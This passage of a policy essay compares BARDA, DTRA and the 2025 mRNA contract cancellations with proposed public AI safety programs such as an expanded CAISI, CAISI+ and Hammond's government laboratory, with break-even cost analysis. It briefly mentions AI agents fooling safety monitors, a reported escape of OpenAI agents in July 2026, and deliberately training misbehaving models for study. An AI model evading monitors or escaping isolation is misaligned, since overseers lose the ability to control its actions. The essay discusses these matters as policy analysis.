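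Splitting shared costs in proportion to budget penalizes an office whose budget is large because it buys expensive things. Suppose a shared computer system costs $1 million a year, and BARDA has half of the combined budget but accounts for a fifth of the use. BARDA would pay $500,000 instead of the $200,000 it would owe based on use, so $300,000 meant for drugs and vaccines would pay for other offices' computing.

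The auditors also chose 30 employees paid from BARDA's funds and asked what they had done during one pay period. ASPR had no records for any of them. The 20 they managed to interview remembered working for BARDA, so bad record-keeping probably explains at least some of the problem. ASPR replied that it had begun to charge by use where feasible and had trained its managers in appropriations law, but the inspector general didn't think this was enough. A second audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *ASPR Did Not Consistently Comply With Federal Requirements for Awarding Research*, criticized how ASPR awarded research contracts.

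A separate account for the agency would be the simplest remedy. The ASPR-wide management budget line that the administration proposed for fiscal 2027 would let Congress see central costs in one place, but it would give BARDA less control over the staff who manage its contracts.

An AI safety agency would have the same problem if it were a small part of a larger department. If NIST diverted 5 percent of CAISI's $11 million, the center would lose $550,000, enough for the salaries of three technical evaluators.

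### DTRA and the roadside bombs

An agency can also drift from its founding purpose lawfully, when Congress or a minister gives it another job. In 2006 the Pentagon created an organization to defeat the improvised bombs that were killing American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. By 2008 it had grown to $4 billion, according to Defense News' *JIDA to Become JIDO Under Defense Threat Reduction Agency* (2016). It shrank as the wars wound down, and in 2015 the Pentagon widened its task from bombs to "improvised threats" of all kinds. Congress then told the Pentagon to put the organization under an existing body, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency took it over on October 1, 2016.

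DTRA's director promised that this work and DTRA's own work on weapons of mass destruction would both be "preserved and enhanced", according to DVIDS, the military's media service. The promise held up fairly well for the counter-bomb work. GAO's *Improvised Threats* (2018) surveyed the military commands that used the counter-bomb organization, and all were fully or mostly satisfied with its support during the move. DTRA also eliminated duplicate training and expected to cut 74 civilian jobs by combining offices.

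But nobody had settled what the new part of DTRA was for. The Pentagon had canceled the directive that defined its job, and "improvised threat" wasn't in the official dictionary of military terms. DTRA drafted a definition so broad that it could have included space, cyber and radiological threats. Its officials wanted flexibility because they couldn't predict what enemies would improvise next. Officials elsewhere in the Pentagon warned that DTRA might take on too many tasks, spread its money and staff too thin, and lose its expertise in bombs.

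A strict definition of an agency's mission can leave it unable to respond to a new danger. If BARDA had been limited to a list of known diseases, for example, it couldn't have responded to COVID-19 in 2020. A loose definition lets officials justify almost any project, and Congress can't tell when the agency has neglected its main job.

The Pentagon resolved the argument in early 2020 by transferring responsibility for countering improvised bombs and small drones to the Army, GAO reports. The bomb work moved on October 1, 2020, exactly four years after the merger. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2021 Budget Estimates* (2020) shows a research cut of $74.8 million, of which $43 million came from counter-bomb programs and the rest from what the agency considered its lowest priorities.

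It's hard to tell how much this detour hurt DTRA's original mission, because GAO examined only what the merger did to the counter-bomb work. But in March 2024 DTRA was still telling Congress, in its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Budget Estimates* (2024), that it "must refocus" on weapons of mass destruction. By its fiscal 2026 request, the agency was focusing mainly on such weapons in China. That could be a sensible response to a changing world, though it is far from the Cooperative Threat Reduction program's original focus on Soviet stockpiles.

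### Canceling the mRNA projects

On August 5, 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that BARDA would wind down its development of mRNA vaccines. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. BARDA ended contracts with Emory University and the company Tiba Biotech, and removed the mRNA work from several others. It also rejected or canceled proposals it hadn't yet funded, including some from Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur. A few contracts in their last stages could finish, and mRNA work elsewhere in the department continued. In May, the department had revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

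Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to spend the money on safer, broader vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutate, and the department gave whole-virus vaccines as an example.

Many scientists disagreed. Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS Announces Wind-Down of mRNA Vaccine Development Activities* (2025) calls the department's claim unsubstantiated and cites evidence that the vaccines protect against severe COVID-19 and death. Vaccine specialist Paul Offit called the decision "just wrong" in AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025) and said it relied on false safety claims. Jerome Adams, surgeon general in Trump's first term, said the decision would lead to deaths, according to BioPharm International (2025).

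Part of the dispute is about what a vaccine is supposed to do. Suppose a vaccine prevents only 30 percent of infections but prevents 80 percent of deaths among people who get infected. Total deaths fall by 86 percent, because 70 percent of the infections remain and each is a fifth as deadly. People could call this vaccine a failure or a success depending on whether they look only at infections or at deaths.

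Kennedy was right that a vaccine that kept working as a virus mutated would be better. Whether BARDA should have given up mRNA to look for one depends on the odds. In the earlier example of a vaccine portfolio, two candidates on each of three independent ideas had a 69 percent chance of at least one success. If the government drops one idea and puts all its money into the other two, with three candidates on each, the chance falls to 63 percent. But if the abandoned idea had no chance of working, the original portfolio's chance was only 54 percent, and the change raises it to 63 percent. The cancellation therefore makes sense if mRNA is close to hopeless against a pandemic, which is hard to believe because it had already produced vaccines during one.

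The decision used one of a mission agency's main advantages, the power to stop a project. An elected government is entitled to change its priorities, and no agency should be free to ignore it. But this case looks worse than an ordinary stop decision because the announcement doesn't identify any milestone that a contractor had missed. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts, including for flu* (2025) reports that the decision followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists. This timing doesn't prove that the pressure caused the decision, but a list of missed milestones would have given outsiders a reason they could check.

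Political cancellations can also affect companies that lost nothing. Vaccine scientist Peter Hotez warned, according to AJMC, that the government might no longer look like a reliable partner. If a company thinks an eight-year project has a 5 percent chance each year of being canceled by politicians, it gives the project only about a 66 percent chance of surviving (0.95^8) and needs a reward about 50 percent larger to justify the same investment. The government may therefore have to pay more for later projects.

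### What could go wrong with AI

An AI safety agency would depend on a few companies from its first day. If four firms build most of the leading models and one stops cooperating, the agency could lose access to a quarter of what it is supposed to study. An honest official might soften a report on a dangerous flaw to get access to the company's next model, even if the company never lobbied or bribed anyone.

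The companies also control much of the evidence. An Emergent employee could remove a yellow tag before an inspection, and an AI developer could as easily leave an embarrassing log out of the files it shares. Johnson & Johnson had its own staff at Bayview by April 2021, and they saw workers repeatedly break the rules meant to prevent contamination. But two months earlier, Emergent had turned down several requests from Johnson & Johnson to visit before the FDA's inspection. An agency that wants its own people inside an AI company should put a right of entry in the contract, and that right should apply even when the company finds a visit inconvenient.

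People also move between AI companies and government. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company has a reason to avoid offending it, while one who used to work there may share its assumptions without noticing.

Company donations, like those to UK AISI's grant program, raise similar questions even without evidence that a donor has changed a decision. The warning sign would be a program that couldn't survive without its largest donor, because its managers would have a reason to please that donor even if the donor never asked for anything.

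The most likely form of drift is toward helping national industry. The more time CAISI's staff spend defending American companies against foreign rules or comparing their products with Chinese ones, the less time they have to look for flaws in American models. Like "improvised threats", the term "AI security" is broad enough to cover all of this work, so the center's purpose could change without a change to its remit.

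Political leaders could also redirect the agency more abruptly. The reported order that CAISI stop publishing its findings took effect without a vote in Congress. A mission agency would have more to lose than an evaluator, since a new minister could cancel every project on monitoring agents as quickly as Kennedy canceled the mRNA work. The staff could archive their research, but the agency would lose its contractors' engineers to other jobs.

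### What the safeguards cost

A second supplier is the most direct protection against dependence on a single one. Suppose it costs $40 million a year to keep a second vaccine plant ready, and each plant has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the second plant cuts the chance of having no supply from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. The second plant is worth the money if losing the supply would do more than about $840 million of harm.

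Hiring a second contractor may not give an agency an independent backup. Two AI monitors from different companies might both rely on the same developer's model to decide which actions look suspicious, and an agent that fooled one would probably fool the other. The agency would have to ask what each product is built on, as Warp Speed might have asked which vaccines were made in the same building. It would also need more expert staff to supervise both teams. If only one company has a model, the agency can't hire a second source of access to it, so it would need a legal right to that access.

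Separating the evaluator from the buyer also guards against bias, because officials who have spent years and millions of dollars on a product want it to succeed. GAO has recommended that the health department give products the same consideration for the national stockpile whether or not BARDA paid to develop them. An AI agency could separate these roles by buying monitors and letting CAISI or UK AISI test them.

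But at Bayview, the government went ahead even though BARDA and the FDA had both found serious problems. A separate evaluator therefore needs some power over the money, such as a rule that the next payment waits until the product passes. If each of three stages waits six weeks for an outside test, though, the project takes about four months longer, and companies might release new models during the delay. In an emergency, the agency's head may need to override the rule, but should have to sign a public statement of the reasons.

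Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude the most expertise. Suppose 40 people are qualified to run an agency's research on AI agents, and 30 of them have worked for a leading developer in the past two years. A two-year ban on hiring from developers leaves ten candidates, some of whom may not want the job. It would usually be better to hire the most capable person, make them sell their shares, and keep them out of decisions about their former employer. The new official still couldn't work on that company, which is a limitation when there are only four large developers. Keeping donors out of decisions on grants and tests is easier, because the agency doesn't lose any staff.

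Publishing milestones in advance would have made the mRNA cancellations harder to present as a scientific judgment, though it wouldn't have prevented them. If the public knows that a monitor must catch 90 percent of unauthorized actions by March, a minister who cancels it in February, when it already catches 93 percent, will have to give a reason other than poor performance. Published milestones also show when officials keep funding a favored project that is failing. The test questions would still have to stay secret. The agency would lose some freedom to change direction quietly when the technology changed, though it could publish a new milestone and explain why.

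Outside audits are worth having but slow. The inspector general's report on BARDA's spending in fiscal 2018 and 2019 appeared in April 2024, and it could only make recommendations. Four of the five recommendations were still open when ASPR's next updates were due in autumn 2025, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Oversight*. Routine records would catch the same problem much sooner. In fiscal 2019 ASPR charged 259 employees' salaries to BARDA's money. If each had spent 15 minutes a week recording what they worked on, the total would have been about 65 hours a week, less than two full-time jobs. An AI agency's engineers would complain about the forms but wouldn't lose much time to them. Protecting whistleblowers is also important, since an anonymous complaint exposed the Bank of BARDA.

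Fixed review dates, perhaps every five years, would make Congress decide whether the agency still had the right mission. Such a review might have settled DTRA's argument about improvised threats sooner. But an agency whose legal authority expired on the review date could become an unreliable customer, especially if Congress missed the deadline, as it did with BARDA's authorization in 2023. Congress could avoid this by requiring a review and a vote on the agency's mission while leaving existing contracts in force until their next milestones.

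## Which large public AI safety programs have been proposed?

Since 2023, think tanks and members of Congress have proposed public AI safety programs that range from tens of millions of dollars a year to several billion dollars in total. Some would enlarge CAISI, the U.S. government's AI evaluator. Others would create a national center with emergency duties, fund much more research, or build a government laboratory that deliberately trains dangerous models. Congress had not funded any of them at the proposed scale by December 2026. None would give a single body BARDA's job of developing defenses, buying them and preparing them for use.

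### A bigger evaluator

The most detailed plan for CAISI comes from the Institute for Progress. The institute listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to the center, and estimated the staff and computing each would need. The tasks include testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, looking for backdoors in foreign models, and telling officials how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. Doing all of this would cost $84 million a year. A "limited" CAISI could run basic tests and write baseline standards for $26 million.

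The Institute wants to prevent a repeat of what happened when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an improvised meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends American critical infrastructure still couldn't use Mythos.

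Most of the $84 million would pay for people:

- $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million for running the evaluations and following AI progress at home and abroad
- $10.2 million for sharing the findings and working with industry and international standards bodies
- $3.5 million for bringing AI experts into government

These four items add up to $52 million, enough for about 150 people at the Institute's estimate of $350,000 each, including overhead. The rest of the $84 million budget covers managers, support staff, computing and outside work. Under the Institute's formula, only about $7 million a year, or 8 percent of the budget, would go to contracts and grants. This budget would make CAISI a much better evaluator but not much more like BARDA, which spends roughly nine-tenths of its money outside the government.

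The plan's closest thing to an operational service is a center where banks, utilities and other companies would report AI-enabled attacks, so that it could warn the others in time to fix the same weakness. CAISI would help set it up with the Department of Homeland Security and the national cyber director. The limited version of CAISI would barely be involved.

Two of the Institute's arguments are weaker than the rest. It expects that CAISI could use a set of tests for many years without major updates and move the engineers who built them to other work. That seems optimistic because models are improving quickly and developers learn to train against published tests. The Institute also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's AI security institute as a share of total government spending. But testing a model costs about the same in a large country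 as in a small one, so the estimate based on staff and tasks is a better guide.

The administration's fiscal 2027 request of $27 million for CAISI is close to the limited version. The Institute suggests that NIST could find the other $57 million by moving money within its main research account, which has about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 percent of it flexible. The shift would take about 7 percent of the flexible part. It would be much harder if Congress also accepted the administration's proposal to cut NIST's total budget by more than half. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to run evaluations for them, in which case CAISI would be selling safety services instead of buying them.

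The EPIC Act, a proposed bill, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work, including fellowships and partnerships at CAISI. The foundation could raise money quickly, but CAISI would then depend partly on donations from an industry it tests. House efforts to strengthen CAISI include H.R. 9363 and a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

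### A national center with emergency duties

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written by a policy fellow for the Federation of American Scientists in 2025, proposed turning CAISI into a larger center called "CAISI+". It would stay in the Commerce Department and have separate directorates for evaluation, emergency response and research. Setting it up would cost $155 million to $275 million, and running it would cost $67 million to $155 million a year. Setup and five years of operations would cost $490 million to $1.05 billion in total.

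The center's director would by law be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put a warning in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call an emergency meeting of senior security officials. This would be a large change from 2026, when former officials described CAISI's staff as reporting informally to a White House office. But the director would have no power over AI companies. The memo leaves the question of such powers to a White House study of whether existing emergency laws are enough, or whether Congress should grant new powers to demand incident reports, get access to models or oversee large computing projects.

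The most concrete product in the plan is a secure computing facility. Some tests require the evaluator to look inside a model, so the evaluator needs a copy of the weights, which a foreign intelligence service could try to steal. The facility proposed in the memo would have a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips with no connection to outside networks. Even the largest version would have only about 3 percent as many chips as the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. Less sensitive tests could run on computers at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

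The facility would have to meet "Security Level 5", the highest level in a RAND guide to protecting model weights, which requires withstanding attacks by the most capable governments. According to the security consultants the memo cites, no existing data center or AI company met this standard. The center would therefore have to pay for new security research before it could finish the building, and if the research failed, the center couldn't safely hold the models it most needed to examine.

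In this one area, CAISI+ would work much like a mission agency. It would write a demanding requirement, pay someone to meet it, and use the result itself. AI companies might later copy the design, but the center would have no duty to help them.

The memo also includes some safeguards against the failures that BARDA and DTRA experienced. Congress would authorize the center for five years and give it its own budget line. GAO would review the center after three years, and the National Academies would judge the quality of its science. A multi-year appropriation would make it easier to plan the secure facility, which the center would begin to build 12 to 18 months after the start.

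The government would have had to start almost immediately for the center to be fully working by early 2027. Instead, the security agencies now run the classified hacking tests, and the Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal work on AI. A new center would have to take over or share some of these duties.

### Research at scale

The Federation also published Kraprayoon's plan for AI assurance research, which would match the type of funding to each technology's maturity. NSF would make small, fast grants for basic questions. DARPA and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, would run riskier programs. Where engineers can define a technical milestone, as with secure computing clusters for training large models, the government would fund focused research organizations and use advance market commitments.

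The White House science office and NSF would set the priorities and publish a yearly survey of progress. DARPA and NSF would jointly lead the consortium of agencies, companies and universities. The fellowship program, at $40 million a year, is the only part with a stated cost. Fellows who did well at managing small grants could go on to run larger programs at NSF or DARPA, so the fellowship would also train the expert managers that a mission agency would need.

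Agencies could begin without a new law because they can already use prizes, fast grants and other transaction agreements. Kraprayoon suggests that they could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money to assurance and security. NSF's AI research budget was estimated a few years ago at nearly $800 million a year, so its share alone would be $40 million to $80 million. But researchers who work on other AI topics would lose the same amount, and Kraprayoon acknowledges that starting this way probably means starting small.

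The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, proposes spending a larger sum, $1.5 billion over five years, on "neuro-symbolic" AI for safety-critical uses. Such systems combine machine learning, which finds patterns in examples, with explicit rules that engineers can inspect. In an aircraft, for example, a learned system might recognize the runway while rules prevent any descent below a safe height. The Institute argues that the most versatile forms of machine learning aren't becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive jobs.

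The proposal averages $300 million a year, about 27 times CAISI's base budget. Existing bodies such as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office would coordinate the investments, and CAISI would set up working groups to develop ways to measure whether the systems are safe.

Putting $1.5 billion into one technical approach carries the same risk as funding six vaccines that share one idea. Rules also can't correct every mistake in the learned part. A system that mistakes a road for a runway may obey every rule about height and still land in the wrong place. The approach looks most promising for machines with a narrow job. It looks less promising for an AI agent that writes software and uses the internet, because engineers would struggle to write rules for everything the agent might do.

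ARI wants Congress to fund assurance research, including ambitious "moonshot" projects, but it gives no total budget and doesn't say which agency should run them. It argues that philanthropy can't supply enough money or support a wide enough range of research. It cites the Human Genome Project as a precedent for a public program that later researchers could build on. Assurance research has no single product as definite as the human DNA sequence, which let outsiders check how much of that project was finished. As a first step, ARI suggests the Reliable AI Research Act, the $10 million prize bill.

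Britain's Alignment Project already funds research of this kind on a smaller scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for faster growth in public and private investment, because spending on capabilities continues to outpace spending on safety. It lists research priorities and doesn't propose an agency, but some of the items could become products, including hardware that would let companies or governments prove they were keeping a commitment without revealing commercial secrets, and secure facilities where outsiders can test models. An agency could write a requirement for either more easily than for "safe AI".

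### A government laboratory

The most ambitious proposal is Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). Hammond proposed a mandatory joint venture between the government and the leading AI companies. Officials at the Energy Department or another civilian agency, such as NIST, would oversee it.

The project would sort AI development into three levels of risk. Companies could continue low-risk work, including nearly all their existing products, without interference. For medium-risk work, such as training a model somewhat more powerful than the best available one, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights private. They could do the riskiest training runs only in secure, government-owned data centers. The computing used in a training run could serve as a rough measure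 of its risk, but officials would have to lower the threshold whenever developers found more efficient methods.

The same network of data centers would let outside scientists study the insides of large models, a field called interpretability, and let government departments train AI on sensitive data without giving the data to a company. Hammond thought interpretability especially needed the help. OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to explain the individual units, called neurons, in the much smaller GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3 percent) received explanations that accounted for at least 80 percent of their behavior.

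Hammond also wanted the government to train models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some that might be dangerous. Researchers could deliberately train a model to misbehave and learn how it did so, an experiment he considered too risky for a private company. He argued that governments could learn about a new danger years before companies could afford to build a model that posed it.

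He estimated that several billion dollars would be enough, at a time when training GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million. That sum would buy a much smaller lead now. The CAISI+ memo mentions a cluster of 200,000 chips at the AI company xAI. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, matching it would cost $6 billion, excluding the building and electricity, and would only bring the government level with one company.

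Hammond admitted that the project might create a superintelligence by accident, but preferred to run that risk under controlled conditions. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provides evidence for both sides of this argument. It showed why researchers need to study dangerous behavior before a system is in wide use, and that AI developers can be wrong about how well they have isolated a model. However, a data center with no outside connection should be harder to escape than the environment OpenAI used.

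### How a safety program differs from a project to build AGI

The name of Hammond's proposal makes it easy to confuse with calls for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Supporters of such a project would judge it by whether their country got a more capable system, usually before a rival did, whereas a safety program should be judged by whether it reduces harm.

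One way to tell a safety program from a project to advance AI is to ask whether it would still have work to do if AI stopped becoming more capable. CAISI would still have models to test, and an assurance program would still have monitors to improve, but a project to build AGI would have failed. By this test, the other proposals are clearly safety programs and Hammond's is a mixture. His interpretability researchers could carry on, but his project would have to stop training more powerful models.

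Safety researchers and model builders in the same laboratory would compete for chips. An official who feared losing a race with China could move chips from testing to training without changing the laboratory's name or total budget. Congress could make that harder by funding the two activities separately and requiring outside approval for any training run that would produce a more capable model than companies already had.

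### Which proposals would buy and deploy defenses?

The proposals differ most from BARDA in what would happen after someone invented a useful defense.

| Proposal | Named outcome | Own budget | Authority to specify and buy | Responsibility for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress: $84 million CAISI | In part: tests, standards and warnings | Yes, within NIST | Services for its own work | Only for its own tests |
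| Federation of American Scientists: CAISI+ | In part: tests, warnings and research | Yes, with its own budget line | Secure computing for its own work | For its own facility and emergency warnings |
| Kraprayoon: assurance research | In part: progress on listed priorities | For the fellowship, otherwise through existing agencies | Yes, for some mature technologies | No single body |
| ARI: assurance research | No | Sum not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
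| New Lines Institute: neuro-symbolic AI | In part: reliable AI for sensitive uses | $1.5 billion, coordinated across agencies | CAISI would help develop safety measures | No single body |
| Hammond: government laboratory | In part: advance knowledge of dangers | Several billion dollars | Data centers and AI for government use | For its data centers and the training in them |

Kraprayoon's plan goes furthest on procurement because it includes advance market commitments, but it doesn't make any one agency responsible for getting the products into use. If a company developed a secure computing cluster and AI developers declined to install it, DARPA, NSF and the other consortium members could each regard its adoption as someone else's responsibility.

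Hammond's plan goes furthest toward getting defenses used, at least for the riskiest work. The government would build secure data centers, and the law would require companies to use them. A larger budget alone wouldn't ensure that use. The plan doesn't include a comparable system for buying monitors and installing them on the agents that companies sell to customers.

CAISI+ would be the easiest to extend, since it would already have testers, secure computers and a separate research budget. Congress could add a small office to buy tools for federal departments and have a different directorate test them. But the memo's $155 million a year doesn't include that office, and a single tool like the hypothetical agent monitor described earlier could cost $26 million.

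### What would $10 billion have to achieve?

The research organization RAND examined the value of spending on this scale in its March 2026 paper *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. According to a summary on the debate site Society Speaks (2026), the paper uses break-even analysis to examine whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Break-even analysis calculates how well a program would have to work to be worth its cost, rather than predicting how well it will work.

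In the simplest case, a program costs C and lowers the probability of a disaster that would cause a loss of L. It breaks even if

reduction in probability = C / L.

A $10 billion program that might prevent a $1 trillion loss therefore has to lower the probability by 0.01, or one percentage point. It would be enough to reduce the chance from 5 percent to 4 percent. The same program needs a much larger effect if the disaster would be smaller:

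| Loss from the disaster | Reduction needed to repay $10 billion | Share of a 5 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points | Impossible |
| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point | One-fifth |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points | One-fiftieth |

The last column matters because a program can't remove more risk than there is. If the $1 trillion disaster had a 0.5 percent chance of happening, even a program certain to prevent it would be worth only $5 billion. So people who agree on the arithmetic can still reach opposite conclusions about the program if they disagree about the size of the risk.

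An AI safety program could also bring benefits by preventing accidents smaller than a catastrophe. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes a future in which AI accidents are a normal part of life, and cites earlier RAND scenarios with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. Suppose there were 100 accidents a year costing an average of $500 million each, or $50 billion in total. Ignoring discounting, a $10 billion program that prevented 2 percent of that damage each year for ten years would repay its cost.

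Jackson also argues that people can reduce the costs by changing how they deploy AI and preparing to recover from accidents. Some of the $10 billion might therefore do more good if it were spent on backup systems for hospitals and power companies instead of research on AI models.

The simple formula leaves out the steps between paying for research and reducing the risk. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening, and a program has a 30 percent chance of producing a working defense. The defense would cut the risk by 40 percent if every company used it, but only half of them do, and the benefit is proportional to use. The expected reduction is

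0.10 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points, which is worth $6 billion. The $10 billion program loses money. If nine-tenths of the companies used the defense, the expected benefit would rise to $10.8 billion, and the same research would be worth paying for. Most of the proposals put their money into the 30 percent, the chance that the research works, and leave the 50 percent to the companies.

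If the government spends the money now and the disaster would come in ten years, a 3 percent discount rate raises the necessary reduction in risk from 1 percentage point to about 1.3. Work that companies would have done anyway doesn't count as a benefit of the program, and any harm the program causes counts against it. If Hammond's laboratory added 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, it would need another $2 billion in benefits to offset that harm.

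On the other hand, the formula counts only avoided losses. More reliable AI could also let hospitals or factories use systems they now consider too risky, and those gains could help pay for the research. If a disaster killed a large share of humanity, a figure such as $1 trillion would leave out most of what people cared about.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce this risk is justified in most of the scenarios in his economic model, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For a $30 trillion economy, 1 percent would be $300 billion a year. He finds that as much as 5 percent could be justified if the danger would arrive within two decades, depending on how effective the spending is.

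A rough calculation shows why the numbers are so large. A person who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying would be paying $5,000 a year if the payment were spread over 20 years. In a country with annual output of $90,000 per person, that is more than 5 percent of output per person. A program that removed only a tenth of the risk would be worth $500 a year per person, or about half of 1 percent of output.

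Even when a program passes the break-even test, part of it may be a waste. Suppose the first $2 billion of a $10 billion program pays for the best projects and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.9 percentage points, while the other $8 billion cuts it by only 0.3 points. The whole program has an expected benefit of $12 billion, so it passes. But the last $8 billion accounts for only $3 billion of that benefit, so Congress would do better to approve the first $2 billion and wait for more good projects.
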